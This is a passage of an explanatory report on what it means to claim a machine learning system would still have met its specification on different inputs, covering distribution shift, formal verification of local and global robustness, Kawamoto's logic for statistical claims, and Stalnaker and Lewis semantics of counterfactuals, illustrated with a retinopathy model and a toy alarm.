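# What It Means to Say a Machine Learning System Would Still Have Worked on Different Inputs

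## The parts of a counterfactual robustness claim

A machine learning system is a program that has learned from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a diagnosis. People who build, buy or regulate these systems want to know how well they have worked and how well they would have worked on inputs they did not receive. A *counterfactual robustness claim* is a claim that, if a system's inputs had differed in a stated way, the system would still have met its *specification*, the condition its behaviour must satisfy.

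"Counterfactual robustness" can also refer to whether advice such as "with a higher income you would have got the loan" stays valid after the lender retrains its model. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) investigates robustness in that sense. In this report, a counterfactual robustness claim is about what happens when the inputs change and the model stays the same.

### A plain claim, taken apart

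A model grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. A nurse photographs a patient's eye, and the model returns the right grade. Someone then says, "Had this photograph been darker, the model would still have graded it correctly." It matters whether this is true. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) cites a retinopathy model that matched certified ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many of the images in a clinical field study in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

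The remark has six parts, and the speaker has stated only some of them. One is the *system*, which could be the model alone or the model together with the camera and any software that screens the images. If that software rejects dark photographs and prompts the nurse to retake them, the whole system may work where the model alone would fail. Another part is the *factual case*, or what actually occurred, which here is this photograph at its real brightness with its correct grade. The *antecedent* is "had this photograph been darker", which is vague because a slightly dim picture and a nearly black one are both darker.

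The *background conditions* are everything else that must be settled before anyone can evaluate the claim. They include the reason the photograph would have been darker. If the room had been dim, the patient's eye would have been the same. But blood leaking inside the eye also darkens the picture, and it is a sign of advanced disease, so the correct grade would have changed too. The specification, "graded correctly", needs a standard, perhaps the verdict of a panel of specialists. The *tolerance* is how far the system may fall short of that standard, such as whether the grade must match exactly or may be one step out.

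Published accounts of robustness cover some of these parts better than others. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) define a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system will maintain stated acceptable behaviour, under specified conditions and by stated criteria. Their example is an image classifier that has to keep a minimum accuracy when a tester adds random noise of a stated severity to the test images. This definition covers the system, the antecedent, the specification and the tolerance, but leaves out the factual case and the background conditions. The noise example doesn't need either, because the tester starts from a stored image and changes only the pixels, so the label stays the same. In a claim about what would have happened in a clinic, nothing guarantees that only the input would have changed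 or that the label would have stayed the same.

Regulation is even looser. Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of robustness. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out that the Act sets no metrics or thresholds, and they ask providers to specify "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The first is harder to specify than it looks, because the measure that matters differs between systems. A filter that selects harmless videos for children should let almost nothing harmful through, even if it hides some good videos. A shoplifting detector may raise false alerts as long as it catches most thieves. A change of inputs could leave either system's overall accuracy unchanged and still make it fail on that measure.

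### "Even if" claims

A *counterfactual conditional* is a sentence of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case." It differs from an ordinary "if" sentence about what did happen, as two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) show. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false. The same difference applies to a model that grades photographs in a clinic. If the records confirm that the model graded every photograph correctly on a certain day, we can safely say "if this photograph was dark, the model graded it correctly," however fragile the model may be. But the records don't establish that "had this photograph been darker, the model would have graded it correctly."

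A counterfactual also depends on unstated facts. Someone who says "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that the match was dry and that there was oxygen in the room. They cannot hold every actual fact fixed, because one of those facts is that the match did not light. The philosopher Nelson Goodman, whose 1947 work on the subject set off much of the later debate, proposed keeping only the facts that are "cotenable" with the striking, but he found that he could not explain cotenability without using more counterfactuals. Most theorists now think the facts to keep depend on context, meaning what the speakers are interested in when they utter the sentence. Engineers have an advantage over ordinary speakers because they can write down their background conditions, though they often don't.

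In the match example, both halves of the sentence are contrary to fact, since nobody struck the match and it did not light. In a robustness claim, the second half of the conditional, its consequent, is usually true. The photograph was not darker, but the model did grade it correctly. Such a claim is naturally worded with "even if", as in "even if the photograph had been darker, the model would have got it right". Goodman called such sentences *semifactuals*. If the model had failed on the actual photograph, someone might say "with better light it would have got this right". That is an ordinary counterfactual, used to diagnose a failure. It is not a robustness claim, because there was no correct result that the change in light could have undone.

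Inferring a robustness claim from a true consequent and an irrelevant change can be a mistake, as when someone reasons that a model got the grade right and the lighting had nothing to do with it, so the model would have got it right in different lighting. Gundersen and Kallestrup (2023), in *Counterfactuals, irrelevant semifactuals and the $1.000.000 bet*, show that this kind of reasoning can lead to an absurd conclusion. They start from the principle that if C is true and A is irrelevant to C, then C would still have been true had A been true. They count A as relevant to C when C would have held with A and would have failed without it. Now take any true C and any A, and suppose that C would *not* have held had A been true. Then A fails the first half of the test for relevance, so A is irrelevant to C, and by the principle C would have held after all. This contradicts the supposition, so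 anything true would have been true no matter what, and someone who has just read a sentence would have read it even if offered a million dollars not to.

Gundersen and Kallestrup treat the result as a paradox and propose to resolve it by distinguishing two readings of such conditionals. For machine learning, the more modest lesson is that "the lighting was irrelevant to the grade" cannot serve as an independent premise for robustness. Anyone who asserts it must already explain what the model would have done with a darker photograph and what the right grade would then have been.

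Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make models' decisions understandable, also use the word semifactual. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI (2026)* describes semifactual explanations as changes to the input that leave the outcome unchanged, and notes that the field has no agreed formal definition of them. On one approach, the explanation is the smallest set of features that guarantees the outcome whatever values the other features take. The consequent in this literature is that the model's output would have been *the same*, whereas in a robustness claim it is that the output would have been *right*. These differ whenever the change in the input changes the correct answer.

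### One patient, or all of them

The claim about the photograph is a *case-level* claim because it concerns one input. A *population-level* claim concerns a distribution of inputs, as in "had the clinic's photographs been darker, the model would still have graded 90% of them correctly". The factual case is then the distribution of photographs the clinic actually took.

Neither kind of claim can replace the other. Suppose a model grades 90 out of 100 photographs correctly. In dimmer light, it would have got ten of those 90 wrong but graded the other ten photographs correctly. The population-level claim is true because the model's accuracy would still have been 90%, but the case-level claim is false for the ten patients whose photographs it would no longer have graded correctly.

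Some specifications make sense only for populations. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical device that estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease, which the patient turns out not to have. This one case can't show whether the device malfunctioned, because an 80% chance of having the disease leaves a 20% chance of not having it. But if the device gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease, something is clearly wrong with it.

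At the population level, the difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and the cases it meets is a *distribution shift*. Write X for the inputs and Y for the correct answers, or labels. The joint distribution P(X, Y) then splits in two ways, as P(Y|X)P(X) and as P(X|Y)P(Y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models (2025)*, which deals with software that tracks what students know, uses these factors to sort the shifts:

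- In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night.
- In *label shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Prevalence is the typical medical case. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of the 78 test cases from Duke were malignant, against 27 of 103 from Emory.
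- In *concept shift*, or concept drift, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, on a bedside monitor that predicts deterioration, considers a hospital that intervenes earlier than the one behind the training data. Patients with the same measurements would then deteriorate less often.

Real shifts are rarely this pure. The Emory patients were also younger than those at Duke, so the masses may have looked different as well. The categories also overlap. Suppose the hospitals differ only in their malignancy rates, which is pure label shift, and some feature of the image is three times as common in malignant masses as in benign ones at both. By Bayes' rule, a mass with this feature has about a 52% chance of being malignant at Emory and a 72% chance at Duke, so P(Y|X) has changed too. A model that learned the Duke probabilities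 would overestimate the risk of malignancy at Emory.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) identifies a deeper problem. Existing theory measures concept shift by comparing the old and new labels at each input and averaging the gap. But the old distribution doesn't determine labels for inputs it never produced, so if the new inputs include any of these, the average can take any value. Chen and Xia avoid this by pairing new inputs with old ones, mostly nearby, and comparing the labels in each pair.

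Their result applies to the textbook example of day and night. If the training data held no night images, nothing in the data makes it true that P(Y|X) is "the same" for night images. Saying that it is the same relies on knowledge about road signs, such as that a stop sign is still a stop sign after dark, and somebody has to supply that knowledge as part of the specification.

### Freiesleben and Grote's definition

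Freiesleben and Grote wanted one definition that would fit the many things researchers call robustness. In their account nothing is robust full stop. A *target* T, the thing that should stay stable, is robust to a *modifier* M, the thing that changes. The *domain* D contains the changes to M that count, and the tolerance α is the largest acceptable change in the target. T is robust to M over D with tolerance α if and only if

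d(T, T|do(M=m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

Here d measures the distance between two states of the target, and do(M=m) stands for an intervention that sets the modifier to m.

Freiesleben and Grote's running example is a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Suppose the target is the model's accuracy, the modifier is the distribution of X-rays it receives, and the domain consists of images from three other makes of scanner. If accuracy is 92% on the usual scanner and the tolerance α is three percentage points, scores of 91%, 90% and 90% on the others make the model robust. A score of 85% on even one of them would mean the model is not robust, even if that scanner is rarely used, because Freiesleben and Grote treat every member of the domain equally. The definition also applies to individual cases, where the target is a single prediction and the modifier is the set of feature values the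 model receives.

On this definition, robustness requires only that the target would remain stable if someone made the changes, not that anyone actually makes them. An untested model can therefore be robust, and a successful test is evidence of robustness, not what robustness consists in. Because the definition itself contains a counterfactual, it makes "would still have worked" more precise but cannot by itself explain what makes such a statement true.

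Freiesleben and Grote consider the objection that a model is just a mathematical function, with no causes in it to intervene on. They answer that models run on physical machines, and that even a plain function can be described causally, though such a description is more elaborate than necessary. Still, because a fixed model with no randomness is a function, anyone can find out what it would have output on another input by running it on that input, but this doesn't show what the correct output would have been.

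Freiesleben and Grote say that the domain, the distance and the tolerance depend on context, so the user has to specify them. They expect a stricter tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent publishers. They see little sense in a universal domain, because every model does worse on some distribution.

The formula also lacks a specification, though this gap is less obvious. It compares the target only with its own undisturbed state, not with an outside standard. If α is three percentage points, a model whose accuracy drops from 60% to 59% passes, even though it may have been useless from the start. Freiesleben and Grote accept this, and regard robustness as worth analysing only in models that already perform well under ordinary conditions. And if d is the absolute difference, a model that improves from 90% to 97% fails. Both problems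 disappear if the target is whether the system meets its specification, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, and α is zero. If the system succeeded in the factual case, the formula then requires it to succeed at every m in D, which is what a robustness claim asserts.

The formula has no symbol for the remaining part, the background conditions. The do-notation relies on a causal model to determine what else would be true when M takes the value m, and the user has to provide that model.

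### A small example: the alarm

A very simple system is enough to show how much can hang on this. A patient has an illness of severity T, a number. (The letter no longer stands for Freiesleben and Grote's target.) A device at the bedside produces a reading R, which equals the severity plus an offset:

R = T + offset.

The system receives only the reading R and sounds an alarm when R ≥ 2.5. Under its specification, it should sound the alarm exactly when the patient's severity T is at least 2, whatever the reading. In the factual case, the severity is 1 and the offset is 1, so the reading is 2. The system stays silent, which is correct because the severity is below 2.

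The case-level question, with no tolerance for error, is whether the system would still have met its specification if the reading had been 3. The alarm would certainly have sounded, because 3 is above the threshold. Whether it should have sounded depends on how ill the patient would have been, and a reading of 3 is compatible with more than one severity of illness.

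## Robustness as truth at every input in a region

One way to settle whether the alarm would still have been right on a different reading is to list the readings that count and require the right response at every one of them. On this *region reading*, a counterfactual robustness claim is true when the specification holds at every alternative in a stated set, and a single failure anywhere in the set makes it false. Most work in formal verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove that programs behave as they should, has this reading built into its definitions. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states the general problem. Given a network f, a set X of admissible inputs and a condition ψ on the output, a verifier has to decide whether

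ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X.

In practice a verifier searches for a *counterexample*, an input in X whose output violates ψ. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

### Inputs near a known one

Researchers first verified networks that control autonomous systems, and then, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recounts, moved on to properties that depend on data, such as robustness. For these, X is usually a ball around an input x that somebody has already labelled. *Local robustness* at x with radius ε means that

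φ(f(x′)) holds for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where d is a distance between inputs and φ is the specification. For images, d is often the largest change in any single pixel.

Published definitions differ in their choice of φ. Some require the network to give x′ the *correct* class of x, while *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires only the class that the network gave x. This second version has the same gap as Freiesleben and Grote's formula, since a model that gives the same wrong class throughout the region satisfies it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, notes that every classifier satisfies the second version at radius zero, because its output for x always matches itself. Even the first version assumes that the correct class of x is also correct for x′.

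Robustness has more definitions when the output is a number. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) defines *standard robustness*, which requires the output to change by less than some δ within the ball, and *Lipschitz robustness*, which requires it to change by at most L times as much as the input. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) describes Lipschitz robustness as the stronger requirement. Lipschitz robustness rules out a large change in output between x and an almost identical input, while standard robustness allows it if the change is less than δ. Two laboratories using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether a network is robust even if they agree on all its outputs.

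In the alarm example, the factual reading is 2. Suppose that the severity T stays at 1 whatever the reading, so the correct response is always silence. The region of radius ε contains every reading from 2 − ε to 2 + ε. Since the alarm sounds at 2.5 and above, the claim that it responds correctly throughout the region is true exactly when 2 + ε < 2.5, which means ε < 0.5. At radius 0.5 the region includes the reading 2.5, which would set off the alarm for a patient who doesn't need it, so the claim is false at that radius and every larger one. The reading of 3 is at distance 1, so the claim is false for any region that includes it. Holding T at 1 is a background condition that we had to supply, because it isn't part of the formula.

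For a neural network, checking one inequality is not enough to settle whether a claim holds at every input in a region. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding such questions exactly is NP-complete for a common type of network, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Many verifiers therefore calculate an outer bound, a range guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce, though it may contain other values too. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a toy network whose two inputs lie between 0 and 1. The calculation bounds the output between 0 and 3, but the output never exceeds 2. The calculation therefore cannot prove the true claim that the output stays below 2.5.

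### System, environment and specification

A ball is only one possible region. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, wanted a scheme that would cover the many definitions in use. They began with the usual form of a verification problem,

S ∥ E ⊨ φ,

which means that the system S, operating in the environment E, satisfies the specification φ. For robustness, S is the model and E is an adversary who changes its inputs. The model fails at an input x if there is a changed input x* that meets three constraints:

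- *Admissibility*: x* belongs to a set of allowed inputs.
- *Distance*: x* is no further than α from x.
- *Target behaviour*: moving from x to x* changes the model's behaviour by at least β.

The model is robust at x if no such x* exists. This is another instance of the region reading, where the region is the set of admissible inputs within distance α of x.

A ball of pixel changes around a retinal photograph consists almost entirely of speckled images that dimming the room would not produce. Dreossi and colleagues discuss methods that use more meaningful changes, including DeepXplore, a testing tool that adjusts an image's brightness or covers part of it. If the admissible set contains only darkened versions of the photograph, the region matches the antecedent of the claim about the darker photograph much better.

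They also describe work in which the adversary searches through scene descriptions, which a renderer turns into pictures, and succeeds only if the *whole system* violates its specification. By that standard, a wrong grade doesn't count as a success for the adversary if the clinic's software screens out the photograph.

Dreossi and colleagues use the environment E to record what the adversary knows, for example whether it can inspect the model's parameters or only see its predictions. This affects how easily someone finds a counterexample, but not whether one exists, so it doesn't affect whether the robustness claim is true. E would also be a natural place to record background conditions, such as why the room was dim, but Dreossi and colleagues don't use it for that.

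### Every input at once

*Global robustness* extends the local condition to all possible factual cases. In its simplest form, which Athavale and colleagues set beside the local one, it requires that

f gives x and y the same class for every x and y in the input space with d(x, y) ≤ ε.

Boetius and Leue (2023) explain in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that global robustness is a different kind of condition from local robustness. One run of the network is enough to check whether x′ is a counterexample to local robustness, because the class that x′ should receive is already known. Global robustness has no labelled input to compare against, so only a pair of inputs can be a counterexample. Computer scientists call a condition that compares several runs of a program a *hyperproperty*.

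A verifier can handle such a condition by treating two copies of the network as one larger network. Until recently, the field's standard language for posing verification problems could not express this directly. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the language assumed one network with one input and one output, so users had to merge the copies themselves. The new version allows several applications of the same network.

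A verifier has to compare pairs of runs only because it has no specification of the correct output for every input. With one, it could check each run separately across the whole input space. Global robustness requires only that outputs be consistent, so a model that gives every patient the same grade satisfies it, even if many of those grades are wrong.

Only a model that gives every input the same class passes the simple version of global robustness, at least when the input space has no gaps. If a model calls one image healthy and another diseased, we can connect the two through a series of images, each within ε of the one before. Global robustness requires the class to stay the same at each step, so the first and last images would need the same class, which they don't have. The alarm fails for every positive ε because it must switch from silent to sounding at some point in the input space.

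Researchers have repaired the definition in several ways. Fukuda and colleagues require that if two inputs differ by at most ε, a chosen numerical output differs by at most δ. This suits a cruise controller, which should not brake sharply because of a tiny change in its sensor readings. Boetius and Leue describe a version in which the network has an extra output meaning "not robust here", and a pair of inputs is exempt if either one produces this output.

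A third repair uses the network's confidence. An earlier definition required the network to give an input and all its neighbours the same class whenever its confidence on that input was above a threshold. Athavale and colleagues found this too strict and propose counting a disagreement only when *both* inputs receive high confidence. In their example, a network is 95% confident that an image shows a dog and, after a few pixels change, 60% confident that it shows a cat. With a threshold of 80%, this breaks the earlier rule but not the new one. They argue that the new rule is reasonable where a system rejects low-confidence answers or refers them to a person.

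These guarantees require a lot of computation, which limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Athavale and colleagues report that local verifiers handle networks with thousands of neurons. The best earlier tool for confidence-based global robustness handled up to 15 neurons, and theirs handles up to 500.

### Datasets as possible worlds

The alternatives so far have been single inputs, but a claim about a population, such as all the clinic's photographs, needs whole datasets as alternatives. *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2019) builds a logic for such claims, and *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) extends it.

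The logic uses a *Kripke model*, a standard structure for reasoning about what is possible or necessary. It consists of a set of *possible worlds*, an *accessibility relation* that determines which worlds count as alternatives to a given world, and a rule for which basic statements are true in each world. In Kawamoto's version, each possible world w is a dataset, and the actual test dataset is one of these worlds. Each entry in a dataset has an input x, a correct label provided by an "oracle" H (such as a human expert), and a label predicted by the classifier C.

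Kawamoto then needs a way to express performance in a world. The formula P_I ψ means that a randomly drawn entry satisfies ψ with a probability in the interval I. The formula ψ ⊃ φ means that φ holds in the part of the dataset that satisfies ψ. Now let h_ℓ(x) mean that the correct class of x is ℓ, and ψ_ℓ(x) that the classifier assigns it to ℓ. *Recall* is the share of the true members of a class that the classifier finds, so

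Recall_{ℓ,I}(x) = h_ℓ(x) ⊃ P_I ψ_ℓ(x).

In Kawamoto's example, a car's classifier detects 95% of the pedestrians in photographs taken on sunny days and 80% of those in photographs taken on snowy days. Both figures describe the data the testers collected and involve no counterfactual.

The counterfactual part comes from the accessibility relation. Let σ_w(x) be the distribution of inputs in world w, and let D measure how far apart two distributions are. A world w′ is accessible from w exactly when

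D(σ_w(x) ‖ σ_w′(x)) ≤ ε.

The operator K then does the work of "for every". K φ is true at w when φ is true at every world accessible from w. The letter comes from epistemic logic, where it stands for knowledge, but nobody has to know anything for K φ to be true here. Robustness is recall with K in front of it:

TotalRobust_{ℓ,I}(x) = K(h_ℓ(x) ⊃ P_I ψ_ℓ(x)) = K Recall_{ℓ,I}(x).

Kawamoto's oracle determines the correct label from the input alone, but a reading of 3 doesn't determine whether the alarm should sound. To fit the alarm to this model, we can count severity as part of the input, even though the alarm ignores it, and choose a distance under which any change in severity exceeds ε. Suppose five patients are ill enough to need the alarm and have readings of 2.6, 2.9, 3.2, 3.5 and 4. The alarm sounds for all five, so recall is 100%. With ε = 0.2, every reading in the worst accessible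 dataset is 0.2 lower. The first patient's reading is then 2.4, which is below the threshold, and recall drops to 80%. With ε = 0.5, the second patient's reading also falls below the threshold, and recall is 60%. "Recall would have been at least 80%" is therefore true at radius 0.2 and false at radius 0.5.

On this definition, robust recall implies high enough recall on the actual dataset. The distance between a distribution and itself is zero, which is never greater than ε, so every world is accessible from itself. (Logicians call such a relation *reflexive*.) If K Recall is true at the actual dataset, then recall is high enough at every accessible dataset, including the actual one.

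The position of K in the formula also matters. If K comes after h_ℓ(x), an image that originally showed a panda still counts as a panda after the change. Kawamoto considers this placement but objects that a human might no longer recognise a panda in the changed image. When h_ℓ(x) is inside K, the oracle labels the changed images again.

K can also apply to measures other than recall, such as *precision*, the share of the classifier's detections that are correct. Kawamoto points out that robust recall keeps the car from hitting a pedestrian, while robust precision keeps it from braking suddenly when no one is there and being struck from behind.

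### From single inputs to datasets

Kawamoto's definition leaves D open. To match the usual research on noise added to images, Kawamoto chooses the *∞-Wasserstein distance*. Picture one dataset being rearranged into another by moving its inputs. Each way of doing this has a longest single move, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is the smallest longest move that any rearrangement can achieve:

W_d(μ₀, μ₁) = min over couplings μ of max d(v₀, v₁),

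where a *coupling* μ pairs the inputs of the first distribution with those of the second, and the maximum runs over all the pairs that it uses.

Limiting this distance is equivalent to limiting the noise in each image. If someone changes every image by at most ε, pairing each original with its changed version gives a coupling with no move longer than ε, so the new dataset is within distance ε of the old one. Conversely, if two datasets are within distance ε, some coupling turns the old images into the new ones without moving any of them by more than ε. Limiting the average move would not be equivalent. If one patient's reading out of a hundred moved by 10 and the rest didn't change, the average move would be only 0.1.

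Robustness at individual inputs can also be stated as robustness over distributions. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that the average loss when each input moves to its own worst position within ε equals the greatest average loss over all distributions within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the original. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the same result and links it to adversarial training, in which a network learns from worst-case versions of its training inputs. For example, if a model is right throughout the ε-ball around exactly 870 of 1,000 test images, its accuracy is at least 87% on every dataset within ε of the test set, and exactly 87% on the worst of them.

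This works only if the labels stay fixed. In *Adversarial flows* (2024), the same equivalence requires a distance that is infinite whenever a label changes, because otherwise an adversary could raise the error rate by relabelling the images.

### How much depends on the region

Once the system, the region and the specification are fixed, a region claim is either true or false, and nobody has to judge which alternative inputs are more similar or more likely. In practice, the system the claim describes may not be the one in use. Roy and colleagues warn that many verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, while the computer running the network rounds them.

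If a claim holds throughout a region, it also holds throughout every part of that region. This inference fails when only the closest alternatives count. *Statistical Epistemic Logic* (Kawamoto, 2019), which sets out the underlying logic, gives further rules. If φ and "φ implies χ" both hold throughout the region, then so does χ. When D is a true distance, a system that is robust at radius ε + ε′ would still be robust at radius ε′ after any shift of up to ε. For example, with the severity fixed at 1, the alarm is robust at radius 0.4 around the reading of 2, so it would still be robust at radius 0.1 after a drift of 0.3.

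But somebody has to choose the region. Kawamoto acknowledges that the set of possible worlds is unspecified and that nobody can enumerate all the inputs an adversary might supply. The logic therefore lets us state robustness properties and work out how they relate, but it provides no method for checking them. Having infinitely many alternatives need not be a problem, since one inequality settled the alarm case for infinitely many readings. Leaving the set unspecified is more serious, because K Recall may have no definite truth value until someone says which datasets belong to the set.

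A true robustness claim can be uninformative if the region is badly chosen. Suppose the bedside device displays only whole numbers. Then 2 is the only reading it can produce in the region of radius 0.9 around 2. If we count only readings the device can produce, the claim is true but adds nothing to the fact that the alarm was right. If we count all numbers, the claim is false because of readings like 2.5, which no patient will ever have. If the region is empty, "every alternative meets the specification" is automatically true, however bad the system. By contrast, Kawamoto's 2019 definition makes the conditional ψ ⊃ φ false when nothing in the dataset satisfies ψ, so a model cannot have robust recall on pandas if the dataset contains no pandas.

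Nearly empty regions occur in practice. Language models represent a sentence as a long list of numbers, and a verifier can check a ball around that list just as it does around an image. In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (2022), the largest radius the researchers could verify was 0.001, while the closest points in their data were about 0.05 apart. The proof was sound, but they concluded that the ball was unlikely to contain another valid sentence.

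A larger region can have the opposite problem. *NLP Verification* (2024) considers a classifier meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a human or a machine. A verifier might prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout a region around one such question. But if the region also contains the numerical form of a sentence with the opposite meaning, the proof guarantees that the classifier will get that sentence wrong. This is hard to check for because there is no way to turn an arbitrary point in the region back into a sentence.

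A region can also be much wider than the claim it is supposed to represent. If the clinic's room had been dimmer, all the photographs would have darkened together. An ∞-Wasserstein ball large enough to include the darkened dataset also includes datasets in which every photograph has its own pattern of noise, chosen to make the model fail. A model could fail on those datasets and still grade every photograph from the dimmer room correctly. The claim that the model would have worked in a dimmer room would then be true even though the model fails on part of the ball.

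## Robustness as truth at the closest alternatives

Someone who says that the model would still have graded a darker photograph correctly is probably thinking of the same patient and the same camera in a room with less light, rather than every image within some distance of the original. The *closest-alternative reading* evaluates such a claim only at the alternatives that make the antecedent true and otherwise differ as little as possible from the factual case. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed its two best-known versions, which differ in how they handle cases where several alternatives are equally close or none is the closest.

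### Stalnaker and Lewis

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, began with how people decide whether to believe an "if" sentence. They add the antecedent to what they already believe, change their other beliefs just enough to stay consistent, and consider whether the consequent is then true. To get from belief to truth, Stalnaker replaced the revised beliefs with a possible world, meaning a complete way things could have been. A *selection function* f takes an antecedent A and the actual world w and picks out one world, f(A, w). "If A, then C" is true at w exactly when C is true at f(A, w). The function has to satisfy four conditions:

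- A is true at f(A, w).
- f picks the "absurd world", where everything is true, only if A is true at no possible world.
- If A is already true at w, then f(A, w) is w itself.
- If B is true at the world f picks for B′, and B′ is true at the world it picks for B, then f picks the same world for both.

The last two conditions put the selected worlds in a single order that starts with the actual world. Stalnaker leaves the rest of the order to context, just as context determines whom a speaker means by "everyone".

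Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, starts from the order itself. Worlds can be more or less similar overall to the actual world, two worlds can tie, and nothing is as similar to the actual world as the actual world is. Lewis writes A □→ C for "if A were true, C would be true". This is true if either

- there is no possible world where A holds, or
- some world where A and C both hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not.

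In the alarm example, each world is a possible reading, the severity T stays at 1, and closeness is distance from the actual reading of 2. The right response is always silence, and the alarm is silent below 2.5. Suppose the reading had differed from 2 by exactly 0.5. The readings 1.5 and 2.5 tie for closest, and the system is right at 1.5 and wrong at 2.5. On Lewis's account, it is false that the system would have been right and also false that it would have been wrong. Stalnaker's function has to pick one of the two readings, so one of these claims must be true, as the principle of conditional excluded middle requires. *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals* (Lewis, 1981) argues that the two accounts are more alike than they look, because a counterfactual is true for Lewis exactly when it is true for Stalnaker whichever way we break the ties.

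Lewis connected the "would" operator to a matching "might" operator, as Finkbeiner and Siber (2023) explain in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*. "If A were true, C would be true" holds exactly when "if A were true, C might be false" does not. In the tied case, the system might have been right and might have been wrong.

Both accounts make a counterfactual *vacuously* true if no world satisfies its antecedent. We are holding the severity at 1, so none of our worlds has a severity of 3. "Had the severity been 3, the system would have met its specification" is therefore true, and so is "had the severity been 3, the system would have failed". Engineers who leave troublesome alternatives out of the model, even by accident, make every counterfactual about them true, just as they would by choosing an empty region.

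### No closest reading

By Lewis's condition, the claim "had the reading been above 2, the system would still have met its specification" is true, even though the system fails at 3. The alarm rightly stays silent at 2.4, which is above 2 and closer to 2 than any reading that sets off the alarm.

No reading above 2 is the closest to 2, because there is always another one halfway between. The example therefore violates the *limit assumption*, that if an antecedent is true at any of the worlds under consideration, there is a closest world where it is true. A simpler rule would require C to hold at every closest world where A holds. Since there are no closest readings above 2, that rule would make every claim about them true, including the claim that the alarm would have sounded by mistake. Lewis's condition avoids this problem because it doesn't refer to a closest world.

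Stalnaker's function must pick one reading. The four conditions allow 2.1, which makes the claim true, or 2.7, which makes it false, and distance from 2 can't justify either choice because other readings are closer. Lewis reports that Stalnaker and the philosopher John Pollock therefore require the limit assumption, which rules out such cases. Lewis rejects that requirement because it is likely to conflict with any plausible account of what makes one world closer than another.

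Dropping the assumption also causes a problem. In the alarm example, Lewis's condition makes it true that if the reading had been above 2, it would have been below 2.1. The same holds for 2.01, 2.001 and so on, but no reading above 2 could be below all of these numbers.

An engineer can restore a closest reading by limiting the precision, but whether the claim is true then depends on the precision chosen, even though the alarm's threshold stays the same. If the device displays tenths, the closest reading above 2 is 2.1 and the claim is true. If it displays whole numbers, the closest is 3 and the claim is false. In the standard double-precision format that computers use for decimals, the next number after 2 is about 0.0000000000000004 higher, so the claim is true, but it concerns a change that no sensor could detect.

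### From a true claim to a false one

Unlike the region reading, the closest-alternative reading doesn't allow *antecedent strengthening*, the inference from "if A, then C" to "if A and B, then C". In Stalnaker's example, a match would light if someone struck it, but not if someone had soaked it in water overnight and then struck it. Similarly, the alarm would have been right if the reading had been above 2, but not if the reading had been above 2 and equal to 3.

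This result is useful for the match, because we can say something true about striking it without first listing everything that could go wrong, but it is a serious weakness for the alarm. The claim about readings above 2 is true as long as the system has some margin above 2, however small. It would still be true if we lowered the alarm's threshold from 2.5 to 2.0001. The claim amounts to robustness within some radius greater than zero, but it leaves out the size of the radius, which is usually what the people relying on the system need to know. And since the "would" claim is true, Lewis's account makes it false that, had the reading been above 2, the alarm *might* have sounded by mistake. A hospital that relied on this could still get a false alarm from a patient with a reading of 3.

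A small change of wording can make the claim even weaker. The antecedent "Had the reading been *at least* 2" is true, because the reading was 2. The closest world is then the actual one, and the claim is true simply because the system was right.

Chaining these conditionals can also lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Suppose the offset had been 2 instead of 1. With the severity still at 1, the reading would have been 3, which is above 2. Had the reading been above 2, the system would have met its specification. Yet the system would not have met its specification had the offset been 2. This matters when different teams check different components. One team may show that a dim room would have made the photographs darker, and another that the model would have worked on darker photographs, but if the second team considered only slightly darker photographs, the two results don't show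 that the model would have worked in a dim room.

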